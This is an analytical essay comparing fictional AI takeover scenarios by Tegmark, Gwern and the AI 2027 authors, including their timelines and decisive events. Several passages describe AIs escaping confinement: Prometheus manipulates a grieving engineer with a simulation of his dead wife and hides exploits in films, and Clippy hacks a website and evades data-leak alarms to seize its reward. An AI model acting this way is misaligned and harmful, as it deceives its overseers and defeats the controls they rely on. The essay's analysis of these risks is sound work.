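# AI takeover stories written by forecasters and researchers, 2017 to 2025

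## What are these stories, and how can their plots be compared?

An AI takeover happens when an AI system, or a small group of people using one, gains lasting control over the world without the consent of everyone else. Novelists and film-makers have imagined takeovers for generations. Between 2017 and 2025, several people who study or forecast AI wrote takeover stories that work out the mechanics in more detail, such as where the computing power comes from, who has to approve a decision and how many days a step takes. Three of these are Max Tegmark's tale of the Omega Team (2017), Gwern Branwen's story about an AI called Clippy (2022) and the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), which has two endings.

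### The three stories

Tegmark (2017) opens *Life 3.0*, a popular book on the future of AI, with a prelude of about 7,000 words in which a secret team inside a company uses its AI, Prometheus, to take over the world. Tegmark is a physics professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Nautilus published a magazine version, *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), that September. In Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, an interview about the book, Tegmark said that people are "so hung up about robots" and that he wanted them to see how much power intelligence gives even without a robot body. He stopped the story before its ending so that readers would ask themselves which ending they wanted. He had written it for the fourth chapter, but his editor suggested moving it to the front. That chapter also covers slower takeovers and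 worlds with several competing powers, and the next one goes through twelve possible aftermaths. The prelude's place at the front of the book somewhat obscures that it is one of many cases Tegmark considered.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist on machine learning, published *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* in 2022. The title plays on Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office. An audio reading takes an hour and five minutes. The headings run from "1 Second" to "1 Century", and the last few have no text under them. Gwern's stated aim was to help readers imagine a very fast takeover "using solely known sorts of NN & scaling effects", meaning the neural networks of 2022 and the gains from making them bigger. The text links to many research papers to support the scenario.

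Readers disagreed about how much the links prove. In the comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* at LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, one person who had read many of the papers could not work out a design for the AI that fitted everything the story says about it. Another objected that the link to MuZero, a game-playing program, does not support the claim attached to it. A third thought it fair to give a source for every step of a single argument. The links seem to show that most of the story's ingredients existed in some form, but no list of papers could settle whether they would combine as they do in the story.

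The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month, and runs to 71 pages according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, four people wrote the content: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 had held up well; Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had worked in AI safety research and policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student specializing in AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

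The team's stated goal was "predictive accuracy." They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations of the same events) and comments from over 100 people. This process produced the "race" ending, in which the AI takes over. They added the "slowdown" ending afterwards to show a more hopeful course. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team also wanted to work out what success would look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. The year in the title was their most likely year for AI that outperforms people at everything, though their medians were later. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about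 four futures in five would move more slowly.

The stories have different aims, so an unlikely step weakens some more than others. Tegmark asks whether something remotely like his tale could happen, so a convenient coincidence or two does not undermine his point. Gwern claims that known methods would be enough, which would be wrong if a step turned out to require an unknown method, but not if it only required luck. *AI 2027* is a forecast, and each lucky event in it makes the forecast less probable.

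### The ideas behind the plots

All three plots rest on an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion. In the passage that Tegmark's prelude quotes, Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

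The argument gives a direction of change but not its speed. It also assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group, KatjaGrace (2014) noted that people invest money to get more money, usually with steady growth, and asked why anyone should expect intelligence to grow more abruptly. One participant answered that a mind improving its own design would be a new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth would itself look explosive to someone from a premodern society. The example of economic growth shows that growth rates can change a great deal, but not that they will.

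*AI 2027* illustrates an intelligence explosion with a worked example. If human researchers halve the cost of training a certain kind of AI every year, and AIs then make the research go 100 times faster, the cost halves every 3.65 days. But if human research would have hit physical limits after five to ten years, the AIs hit the same limits after roughly 18 to 37 days. In this example, an intelligence explosion fits several years of research into a few weeks and then levels off, and how far it goes depends on how much was left to discover.

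Forecasters call the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it a takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines a slow takeoff as continuous progress that outsiders can observe, even if it accelerates, and a fast one as sudden gains that outpace outside observation. *AI 2027* doesn't fit either definition neatly, because its AIs improve step by step but mostly out of public view. Duration is easier to compare. A takeoff is fast if it takes between a few hours and about a year, and the shortest are often called hard takeoffs. Gwern's story describes a hard takeoff. The takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts about a year, though its authors thought a pace up to five times slower or faster was plausible.

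Speed matters more if the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. A misaligned AI need not be hostile. *AI 2027* distinguishes an AI whose training has left it somewhat dishonest, but which mostly does its job, from one that understands that it wants something different from its developers and schemes to get it. It calls the second kind "adversarially misaligned". A takeover doesn't strictly require misalignment, because a few ambitious people could also use an obedient AI to take over.

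In every case, the winner needs a large enough lead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book the reading group was discussing, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the size of the lead needed depends on the period, since a technology that could have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

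Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in the reading group, considered how big the lead would have to be for a project with a budget of a billion dollars. If the project became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would have only a modest share of world output. Christiano thought it more likely that someone would confiscate such a firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with stealing everyone else's, unless a rapid change caught most of the world by surprise. This is a serious objection to any plot in which a company simply outgrows its rivals, and it explains why secrecy and speed matter so much in these stories.

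The same group argued about Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Sceptics pointed out that disease and local rebels had helped them enormously. Kokotajlo joined the thread some years later and replied that an AI would have local help too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them, and "when the dust settles, somehow the AI is in charge". If that is right, a story in which humans make many of the decisions can still be about an AI takeover.

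*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the holder of a decisive lead could forcibly stop every other AI program, which would lead to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-maker at the top. But a holder may choose not to use its lead. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for about four years after 1945 and did not try to conquer the Soviet Union with them, though members of the reading group doubted that an attempt would have succeeded.

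### How to compare the plots

In the older kind of plot, familiar from the *Terminator* films, a military computer becomes self-aware, its operators try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war. Nearly all the decisive events happen in quick succession, and the survivors spend the rest of the story fighting robots.

With everything so close together, it is easy to treat several different things as one event. At least five need separating:

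- A jump in ability. The system becomes able to do something important that it could not do before. Possibly nobody notices.
- An awakening. The machine abruptly becomes aware of itself, or starts to act as an agent with aims of its own.
- An escape or launch. The system gains a way to act on the outside world. In an escape it gets past its developers' barriers, and in a launch the developers put it to work themselves.
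- A human choice. Somebody who could have done otherwise picks one course over another.
- A final strike. The AI, or the group behind it, destroys or subdues whoever could still resist.

A story can leave some of these out or put years between them. The Omegas launch Prometheus without any awakening. Clippy has an awakening while its researcher is asleep. The best-known event in *AI 2027* is a choice made by humans, in a 6–4 committee vote.

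The plots can be compared by asking four questions about each. Who makes the decisions? How many people had the power to stop the takeover, and how many of them knew there was something to stop? The second number is often far smaller. How long does the story take to reach the point of no return, after which nobody in it can prevent the ending, whether or not they know it? Which events does the ending depend on?

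The removal test deals with the last of these. A reader takes one event out, leaves the rest of the story's world as it was, and considers whether the story would still end the same way. If it wouldn't, the event is a decisive moment.

We can try this on an invented plot in which an electricity company uses an AI to balance the national grid. On Monday a manager approves an update that makes the AI much better at planning. On Tuesday a technician breaks a rule by plugging a laptop into the control network, and the AI copies itself out through the laptop. On Friday the AI blacks out the capital, and the government surrenders.

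Friday's blackout is the most dramatic event in the plot, but it fails the test because removing it changes little. The AI has already spent three days spreading through the country's substations, so it could cut the power on Saturday or just threaten to.

The effect of Tuesday's events is harder to judge. If forty technicians break the same rule every week, the AI gets out on Wednesday instead. If this was the only laptop, and the company was going to undo the update on Wednesday morning, then the ending depends on one technician who didn't know anything was at stake. Without Monday's update, the AI can't plan an escape, unless the company's suppliers were about to install the same update anyway. The point of no return falls somewhere between Tuesday and Friday, but nobody in the story notices it, and the several people who could have prevented the ending don't know that they could.

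So the answer depends heavily on what else would have happened in the story. A delay counts as a different ending only if something in the story would have used the extra time. The test is also known to fail when either of two events would have been enough on its own. If two technicians plug in laptops on the same afternoon, removing either one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter, yet removing both saves the country. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the remedy is to remove events in groups as well as one at a time. Lifland said on AXRP that the outcome in the race ending of *AI 2027* is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, and that the particular weapon in the text is only one way of getting there.

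In fiction, nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence is what the author wrote about the alternatives, followed by inference from how the story's world works. *AI 2027* includes a second branch from the same starting point, but the comparison is imperfect. AI Futures Project describes this slowdown branch as the team's best guess at what would lead to humans remaining in control, which means the team chose the kind of ending first and then looked for the most likely way to reach it, rather than changing one decision and following the consequences.

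## Does one weekend decide the outcome in Tegmark's Omega Team story?

The most dramatic part of Tegmark's story takes about 60 hours, from a Friday morning to a Sunday night. In that time Prometheus goes from being slightly worse than its makers at a single job to producing a film that moves some of them to tears. The takeover itself then takes years and involves film rentals, factories, news channels and elections. Tegmark therefore has to explain both how the AI improves so fast and why nobody stops its owners in the years that follow.

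### The weekend

The Omegas are a research group inside a larger AI company, where most of their colleagues see them as likeable dreamers. The CEO chose them for idealism and ambition as well as talent. They believe that if they don't build general AI first, someone less idealistic will, and Tegmark compares this motive to that of the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project.

Prometheus starts out far behind humans in many areas. The Omegas have concentrated on one skill, programming AI systems, because they accept Good's argument and expect a machine with that skill to acquire the rest on its own. At 9 a.m. on a Friday, while their families believe they are on a company retreat, they set it to work improving itself. It is slightly worse at the job than they are but vastly faster. Version 2.0 is ready by 10 a.m. and is still subhuman. Version 5.0, at 2 p.m., far exceeds the team's benchmarks,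 and by nightfall they have version 10.0. New versions arrive at a fairly steady rate of about one an hour, so the acceleration the Omegas notice must come from larger improvements in each version.

That night the Omegas put version 10.0 of Prometheus to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online chores, such as transcribing recordings, for small payments. It can do about half of the kinds of chore acceptably. For each of these, Prometheus writes a program that can do only that chore, and the Omegas run the programs on computers rented from Amazon's cloud service. Each dollar spent on computing earns more than two dollars, usually within about eight hours, and they spend the earnings on more computing. The programs work through thousands of accounts that the Omegas opened under invented names over the preceding months.

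Tegmark's rates of return are consistent. Money that grows by 9% an hour doubles in eight hours (1.09⁸ ≈ 1.99) and grows about eightfold in a day (1.09²⁴ ≈ 7.9), as he says. He doesn't say how much the team starts with, but the money could double six times between Friday evening and Sunday evening, growing 64-fold. About $16,000 would therefore be enough to reach $1 million by Sunday night.

The volume of work is harder to believe. The Omegas stop at about $1 million a day to avoid attention. With 5,000 accounts, each would have to earn $200 a day from small tasks. Tegmark puts the human competition at tens of thousands of people, and 50,000 people averaging $20 a day would together earn $1 million. The Omegas might well be earning as much as the site's entire human workforce, and Amazon would probably investigate.

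The Omega Team first considers computer games for its next product. The team expects Prometheus to make a hit in 24 hours with $1 million of computing, and hopes for $250 million in the first week of sales. That would mean doubling the money about once a day for eight days (2⁸ is 256), which takes a return of about 2.9% an hour. Tegmark rounds this to 3%. This growth is slower than that from the piecework but could continue for much longer before the market ran out.

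A cybersecurity specialist on the team talks the Omegas out of making computer games. They don't know how Prometheus's goals might change as it rewrites itself, so they rely on boxing, which means keeping an AI cut off from the internet and from other means of acting on the world. The main system has no internet connection and can only send messages and documents to one computer that the team controls. The chore programs run inside "Pandora's Box", a simulated computer so simple that a transcription program can receive one audio file, produce one text file and do nothing else. The Omegas wipe its memory after every job so that it can't learn from one job to the next. A computer game wouldn't work in such a box because it needs full use of the player's machine, and a curious player might also take the code apart and discover what is inside.

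The Omegas choose animated films instead, reasoning that people watch films but don't run them as software. By Sunday morning Prometheus can watch a two-hour film in about a minute, so it studies a few hundred in several hours. Its first film, a comedy in the style of *Frozen*, uses up most of the day's $1 million. The Omegas watch it that night.

### The years that follow

The film site opens the next Friday. The first episode of each series is free and the others cost 49 cents each. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and passes $100 million a day after three, which at full price means more than 200 million paid episodes every day. That tenfold rise in two months is a doubling about every 18 days, much slower than the doubling every eight hours during the first weekend. Prometheus keeps getting better at making films, but the business grows more slowly because people have to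 hear about the site, find the time to watch and pay.

From here on, nearly every step also depends on human work. To improve the hardware, the Omegas hire scientists and engineers in several places and give them research reports written by Prometheus, passing these off as the work of colleagues at other sites. The engineers still have to read, test and build. Within two years the Omegas have the best computers in the world, which they use only to upgrade Prometheus. Companies that the Omegas secretly own bring out inventions such as a battery that stores twice as much energy as a laptop battery at half the mass. Robots gradually replace most workers in industries from farming to construction, and the companies spend part of their profits hiring many of the same people for community projects.

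Within a year of the launch, the Omegas also own news channels all over the world. The channels carry no adverts, cost nothing to watch and lose money on purpose. In a divided country, each political camp has its own channel, which appears to belong to a different company. Around the end of the second year, the Omegas start using the trust they have won. Through news stories, dramas and free online courses, they gradually push people toward nuclear disarmament, better relations between old enemies and seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, cuts to military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies.

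Tegmark describes the common purpose of the slogans, which seem to mix left and right, as eroding every existing power structure. Five of them weaken states directly. The other two call for democracy, which gives the owner of the most trusted media more say over who governs, and for responsible companies, which take over the services that governments give up.

Parties that adopt the slogans win election after election with candidates Prometheus has picked. Winning votes by raising incomes is fairly cheap. According to Tegmark, the poorest half of humanity earned about 4% of the world's income before Prometheus, so doubling their income would cost about 4% of that total. Companies that had captured a large share of the economy could afford it. The Humanitarian Alliance, which begins by coordinating the companies' good works, ends up with a budget far larger than those of all governments combined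 and takes over most of their work. A few dictators hold out until coups or uprisings remove them.

Tegmark gives no dates after the second year, but in chapter 4 of *Life 3.0* he says that the takeover took "many years." It could have gone faster, since it was slow partly because of the Omegas' scruples and partly because running the world is difficult in practice. The Omegas hold Prometheus back for fear that it will escape, and their CEO prefers to gain power by winning elections rather than by killing people. In the same chapter Tegmark imagines a CEO with the long-term goals of a Hitler or a Stalin, who skips the elections by releasing a slow-acting germ and then offering the antidote only through a surveillance bracelet.

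### Why nobody else decides anything

At least early on, thousands of people have the power to stop the takeover, but almost none of them know it is happening. Amazon could close the accounts. Governments could look into who owns the new companies. Journalists could visit the studios that supposedly supply the films, though the Omegas have placed these studios in towns like Yakutsk and Tiruchchirappalli because few reporters would bother to go there.

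The Omegas keep their employees ignorant by dividing up the work. They hire real screenwriters as cover, and with so many subcontractors in different countries, most employees assume that someone elsewhere is doing the rest of the work. The staff of the new data centres believe they are running an ordinary cloud business. When outsiders correctly speculate that the film company has a powerful AI, spokespeople in a new Manhattan office repeat a cover story that they may believe.

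Some of the helpers must know more than that. The lawyers who hide the companies' common ownership presumably know about it, and somebody has to deliver the bribes that Prometheus recommends, yet none of the helpers ever talks. If, for illustration, the chance of exposure were 2% a month, the secret would survive for five years only about 30% of the time, and at 5% a month, less than 5% of the time. A plan that depends on years of secrecy therefore needs a lot of luck or skill. In chapter 4 Tegmark concedes that hiding such a large project from state surveillance would be hard even with 2017 technology.

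Secrecy also deals with Christiano's objection that somebody would confiscate the assets of a firm that grew too powerful. At $100 million a day, the film company takes in about $36.5 billion a year, which is a lot for a film company but very little compared with the resources of the world's armed forces. Even so, an army can't seize all of the group's businesses if nobody knows they are connected.

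Powerful people resist but achieve very little. The political right finds that its opponents have adopted its slogans, and that the tax cuts mostly help the companies destroying its supporters' businesses. The left dislikes the cuts to public services but can't deny that the services have improved. Old industries compete for bailouts. Investment firms notice that someone keeps beating their trading programs but never find out who. All of these people make choices, but only about how to respond to the effects of a plan they don't suspect exists.

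Where secrecy might not be enough, the Omegas rely on Prometheus's planning to identify whom to flatter, whom to expose and which candidates will win. This lets Tegmark tell readers that a superhuman planner has solved a problem without working out a solution himself. The political stages of the takeover depend on this more than the early business stages, where he gives prices and dates.

Humans carry out the takeover. Prometheus shows no aims of its own. It produces text, films, designs and small programs, and people decide what to do with them. The Omegas buy the advertising and recruit the staff themselves because they don't trust Prometheus to do it, and they refuse to build robot factories that it could control. It is less clear how much they decide, because Prometheus gave them a detailed growth plan in its first week and has revised it ever since. If they couldn't have come up with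 the plan themselves, they may also be unable to tell when it is bad.

### Which events does the ending depend on?

If the Omegas had launched a week later, the story would end the same way, because no rival is close enough to take advantage of the delay. If they had never launched, there would be no takeover until someone else built a similar machine, if anyone did. The launch is therefore decisive, but the Omegas made most of the decisions in the preceding months, when they opened the false accounts, set up shell companies and prepared the film site. The jump in Prometheus's ability matters just as much, and nobody chooses it. If Prometheus had stalled at version 2.0, the Omegas would have had no films to put on the site.

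The plot depends less on the speed of the jump than on the absence of competitors, which has to last for most of the takeover. If Prometheus had taken six months to reach version 10.0, the Omegas would have lost six months out of many years, which would change the ending only if a competitor were near.

The decision against computer games is harder to judge. If the Omegas released games, code they don't understand would be running on a huge number of home computers within weeks. If Prometheus wanted to escape, it could, and the world would probably still end up under a single power, but with the AI in charge. If Prometheus were content to serve, the games would only make the Omegas richer sooner. The specialist's advice could determine who wins without preventing a takeover. It is also only one of several precautions, and it does no good if another fails.

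No government ever discovers the project, so the test here means adding an event instead of removing one. Tegmark does this himself in chapter 4, where heavily armed federal agents storm the headquarters without warning, arrest the Omegas for threatening national security and put their technology to work for the government. He adds that the raiders might really be working for a foreign state or a competitor. Either way the Omegas lose, but whoever captures Prometheus could attempt a takeover of their own.

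A raid in the first few weeks would almost certainly have stopped the Omegas. After a couple of years it would have been less effective, because they had data centres around the world whose owners had no visible connection to one another. Once the Alliance was richer than all governments combined, probably no government could have stopped them. The point of no return seems to come after the second year, when the Omegas owned the channels that would have reported the scandal, but before the Alliance replaced the state. People living through that period would have seen little more than a series of elections.

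The weekend makes the takeover possible but does not decide the outcome. For at least two years after it, a raid, a leak by a lawyer or a rival AI like Prometheus could still have changed who ended up in control.

### When the box fails

In the prelude, the Omega Team keeps Prometheus confined. In chapter 4, Tegmark calls it "highly likely" that the confinement would fail, since even he and his readers can spot glaring flaws in the arrangements. He then retells the story with Prometheus escaping. In this version, the closest thing to an awakening happens gradually, as Prometheus improves and forms an accurate picture of itself and the people confining it.

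Prometheus could want to escape without any malice. Suppose the Omegas have given it the goal of helping humanity flourish as fast as possible. Tegmark compares its position to that of the last adult on Earth, locked in a cell by kindergartners who want the adult's help. The adult can't show them how to plant food, because they fear an escape, and written instructions won't help until they learn to read. Even an adult who wanted only the best for the children would try to get out. Prometheus can likewise see that the Omegas' caution slows everything down and gives other people more time to thwart the plan.

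Tegmark's longest example is about Steve, a junior Omega whose wife has recently died. Prometheus identifies him by his typing patterns and spelling mistakes. During a night shift, it shows him a simulation of his wife, assembled from her videos, posts and stories. The simulation persuades him to switch on the camera and, the following night, to connect his wife's old laptop, which has had no security updates since her death. Prometheus hacks it within seconds. When Steve opens the laptop at home, hidden software spreads through a neighbour's wireless network to computers around the world. One of them then attacks the Omegas' gatekeeper computer from the outside, where its defences are weaker.

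A rule that two people must always be present might have saved the Omegas from this, but Tegmark describes other ways for Prometheus to escape. It could hide data in a film that takes over any computer with an outdated video player. It could also hide a puzzle in the dialogue. A viewer called Fred solves one, then builds and runs the program it describes, and he is so pleased with his $10,000 in bitcoin that he tells no one. Taking Steve out of the story therefore changes little, since Fred or a hacked video player would let Prometheus out instead. The escape is overdetermined, like the plot with two careless technicians. Tegmark also says that the best escape methods would be ones no human can imagine. That may be true, but no reader could check it, and a writer could use it to make any precaution fail in any story.

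Once out, Prometheus carries out something like the Omegas' plan, but much faster. It earns its first million in a day on Mechanical Turk, moves to rented cloud computers and goes straight into the games business that the Omegas had rejected, using a fifth of the players' processing power for its own work. It hires human spokespeople who don't realize that almost everyone they meet on video calls is a simulation. It also has its own control problem, because it has to keep its many parts, running on different machines, working toward the same goals. Tegmark does mark a point of no return in this version, which comes when Prometheus has nuclear-powered robot factories in uranium mines that nobody knows about. The last sceptics change their minds only when robots start settling the solar system.

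### Would a weekend like this be possible?

Tegmark points out that both versions assume that AI ability rises from subhuman to vastly superhuman within days and that a single power ends up in control. He calls both assumptions controversial and says nobody knows whether they are likely. If the rise took decades, it could instead lead to a multipolar world, in which several AIs, companies or states have comparable power. In that case, other companies would offer AI labour for the same online chores, the price would fall to almost nothing, and the Omegas would never make the money that pays for the rest of their plan.

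Tegmark also explains why an AI's rise could be slow. Suppose the first human-level AI costs $1 million per hour of human-level work. Its makers would keep paying human programmers to improve it, and the cost would fall gradually. Rapid self-improvement would begin only once the AI was much cheaper than a programmer. Prometheus skips this stage because the Omegas start with bad software on a vast amount of hardware, so it can improve many times over just by rewriting its code. It also has a copy of much of the web to learn from once it is capable enough.

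The book was well received overall, and Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* (2017) mentioned favourable reviews in both *Science* and *Nature*. The economist Robin Hanson was much less convinced. In Overcoming Bias' *Tegmark’s Book of Foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion), he objected that the plot needs a general method of becoming more intelligent, which one small team can find, keep secret and then apply to almost any task with little practice. People, by contrast, mostly learn particular skills and are bad at transferring them. Technologies have usually improved gradually, and the leading teams have usually had only modest leads. The closest precedent Hanson could find was the human ability to talk, reason and copy one another, and our ancestors took roughly a million years to take over the planet with it.

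Hanson exaggerates the story in his summary. He describes Prometheus taking over the world within months and without vast amounts of hardware, whereas Tegmark describes a takeover lasting many years and, in chapter 4, stresses how much hardware the Omegas had. Hanson's main objection still holds. He accepts that a team with a fast enough way to grow could stay ahead, but points out that this is little evidence that any team is likely to find one. Tegmark had already conceded part of this. He writes in the chapter that he explores the most rapid scenarios because people need to understand them unless they can show them to be extremely unlikely, and he doesn't claim that they are the most probable. His reasoning supports taking precautions against such a weekend, but leaves open how likely one is.

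Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, calls the tale "Asimov-esque" and complains that Tegmark shows no interest in the practical difficulties of building such a machine. Impett says many AI researchers would doubt that a machine without a body could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter rather than by touch. This objection is a bigger problem for the inventions than for the films. Tegmark acknowledges that research normally takes years because it takes many rounds of trial and error. Prometheus gets around this by working out new physical effects in advance, so the engineers only have to understand and build what it describes. Better reasoning could plausibly reduce failed experiments, but the plot depends on it eliminating nearly all of them in field after field.

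Other critics objected to how Tegmark presents his scenarios. Rose (2017) wrote in *When Machines Run Amok* that Tegmark's failure to refute or champion most of the book's possible futures made the exercise "seem divorced from reality", though Rose recognized that Tegmark wanted readers to choose for themselves. The complaint applies more to the long list of aftermaths than to the Omega story, because Tegmark discusses that story's weak points in some detail.

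Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, asked of the book in general what happens when two AIs fight over scarce resources. In the Omega story, Prometheus never meets another AI. A competitor two years behind would be ready just as the Omegas were starting to use their viewers' trust to win votes. The Omegas would have more money and better hardware, and perhaps the means to buy or sabotage the newcomer. But for the first time, somebody outside the team would know what an AI like Prometheus could do, and might start to wonder who owned the Omegas' companies.

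## Which events does the machine's takeover depend on in Gwern's Clippy story?

In Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a takeover that nobody planned begins when a tired researcher starts an overnight computing job to answer a complaint about his paper, then goes out to the bars. By the next day the program has escaped. A week later nobody can stop it, and within a month humanity has lost the planet. Nearly all the important events happen under two of the story's headings, "1 Day" and "1 Week".

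### A routine run

The researcher works at MoogleBook, an invented technology giant, on a system called HQU that breeds computer programs. A run starts with random code, tests it on a huge variety of simulated games, then keeps and varies whatever scores best. This process eventually produces neural networks, then methods for training them, and finally a method for learning continuously from one task to the next. Most runs fail. A reviewer has asked for error bars, which would show how much the results vary with settings such as the batch size (the number of examples the system processes before each adjustment). The researcher thinks the request is pointless but starts another run anyway.

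In the story, an agreement called the Taipei Entente requires a month's notice and an ethics board's approval for any run above 50,000 petaflop-days, or about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Regulators chose this limit to prevent a repeat of an earlier accident, which had probably taken more than 75,000 petaflop-days. HQU's run stays below the limit, but the limit doesn't count the computing that went into the datasets and older models HQU builds on.

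Real developers have since gone far beyond this limit. The blog post *the singularity* estimates that training a model like OpenAI's GPT-4.5 takes around 2 × 10²⁶ operations, about 46 times the limit. No AI took over the world as a result, which is weak evidence that sudden jumps like HQU's are uncommon at this scale. It is weak because HQU learns by a different method and Gwern also describes the jump as unlikely.

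Within the first hours, HQU makes one slightly better choice than usual and the gains compound. Gwern offers several possible explanations without picking one. HQU might have added one useful line of code, fixed an invisible memory error, benefited from a faulty chip that gave it too many resources, revived a design that people had abandoned decades earlier, or just avoided a lot of small mistakes. All of these sound like things that happen in machine learning, but readers can't check whether any of them would be enough to produce those gains.

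### "HQU now has an I"

At 3 a.m. HQU "groks" a set of tasks, meaning it suddenly finds the general rule behind examples it had already learned to get right. The rule includes the idea of an agent living in a world, which HQU applies to itself. Gwern writes, "HQU now has an I." This awakening coincides with a jump in ability. On the researcher's graphs, the event would have looked like a small bump.

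HQU's "I" matters to the plot because it lets HQU work out how its own actions affect its reward, the score its training pushes it to increase. Gwern isn't making a claim about consciousness. The narrator later insists at length that Clippy only "fake-thinks", and a reader asked whether Gwern believed this. Gwern replied in the comments on *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* that the passage was meant to make fun of people who say such things, and that consciousness is irrelevant to AI safety unless the lack of it leaves a machine with some fatal gap in its abilities.

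Soon afterwards HQU reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy, which behaves well at first and later turns on people in order to make paperclips. Censors had removed politically sensitive material from the training text, but their list apparently didn't include "paperclip". HQU is extremely good at predicting text, partly because it works out what kind of character is speaking. It notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own and assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. It then imagines the end of Clippy's story, in which Clippy seizes the computers that hold its reward, sets the reward to an enormous value and takes over the world so that nobody can ever interfere. HQU knows that its developers wouldn't want this, but it doesn't care.

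Once the belief has reached 0.1%, Gwern says it is growing by one unit of log odds per hour. Log odds are the logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Gwern doesn't name the base, but elsewhere in the story puts log(1000) at about 7, which is right for natural logarithms. On that scale, a belief of 0.001% is ln(0.00001/0.99999) ≈ −11.5, 0.1% is about −6.9, and even odds are 0. Adding one unit an hour multiplies the odds by about 2.7 every hour. At that rate, HQU would need 4.6 hours to get from 0.001% to 0.1% and another 6.9 hours to reach even odds, at about 2:30 p.m. counting from 3 a.m.

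HQU escapes earlier, while the researcher is still asleep. If he sleeps until eleven and HQU's belief that it is Clippy grows at a steady rate, that belief would be only about 3% when it escapes. HQU can act like Clippy without believing that it is Clippy because, as in Pascal's wager, the imagined payoff is large enough to outweigh the low probability. If a takeover is worth a million ordinary rewards, a 0.001% chance of one is worth ten.

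HQU's evidence is poor because much of it comes from HQU's own behaviour. It becomes inclined to learn hacking because Clippy would do so, then treats that inclination as a sign that it is Clippy. But the payoff alone could draw HQU to hacking whether or not it was Clippy, in which case its interest in hacking shouldn't change the odds that it is Clippy. A system that has learned from predicting text could plausibly make this error, because a character who starts behaving like a villain usually continues to, and HQU predicts its own behaviour as it would predict a character's.

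Commenters disagreed about whether the plot needs the web page. Several thought that HQU could just as well have read about a friendly AI and identified with that. One pointed out that HQU would lose little by trying to be friendly first, since it could still take over if it later discovered it was Clippy. Another answered that stories about friendly AIs wouldn't help HQU get more reward, whereas Clippy's plan would. If so, HQU only gets the idea sooner by reading the page, and a system that already knows how to control other software would probably have thought of it anyway. But if HQU could just as well have identified with a friendly AI, the takeover depended on a censor's word list. One worried reader asked whether Gwern could keep web crawlers away from the story, and another posted a long mock-historical argument that AIs are more likely to turn out like CelestAI, a much kinder fictional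 AI obsessed with ponies.

### Hiding or hurrying

MoogleBook wants AIs that can do errands online, so it trains HQU on live websites. One of the sites is badly built. HQU uses a well-known type of attack to break into the computer that runs the site and copies itself there, after which Gwern calls it Clippy. The copy is about 50 terabytes. MoogleBook has alarms for data leaving the company, but its staff no longer think of 50 terabytes as a lot, and the alarms don't go off.

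Clippy now has to choose between hiding and moving fast, without knowing whether anyone has noticed its escape. There is still only one Clippy, so hiding could be fatal if someone is looking for it. If nobody has noticed, a quiet approach over years or decades would be more likely to succeed. Clippy assumes that whoever trained it must have kept careful records, imagines them already tracing it, and chooses speed. In fact nobody is watching, and Gwern calls the choice Clippy's biggest mistake, though an understandable one.

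Whether Clippy should hurry or hide depends heavily on how likely it is that somebody has already noticed it. Suppose that hurrying works 70% of the time, and that hiding works 90% of the time if nobody has noticed and never if somebody has. If p is the probability that somebody has noticed, hiding succeeds with probability 0.9 × (1 − p), so hurrying is better only if p is above about 22%. Clippy seems to think p is much lower, since it "feels sure" that it would be dead by now if anyone had detected it. It hurries anyway, because it isn't completely sure and the rewards are enormous. But the size of the reward doesn't favor either plan, because both aim at the same reward. If p is 1%, Clippy should hurry only if hiding would improve its chances by less than about one percentage point when nobody has noticed.

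Clippy could also have made a few dozen quiet copies of itself and then waited, which would have removed the danger of a single fatal blow without alarming anyone. Gwern doesn't explain why Clippy ignores this middle course, but a fast takeover does make for a much better story and fits its weekday headings. The AI in *AI 2027* could also stay inside the company that trained it.

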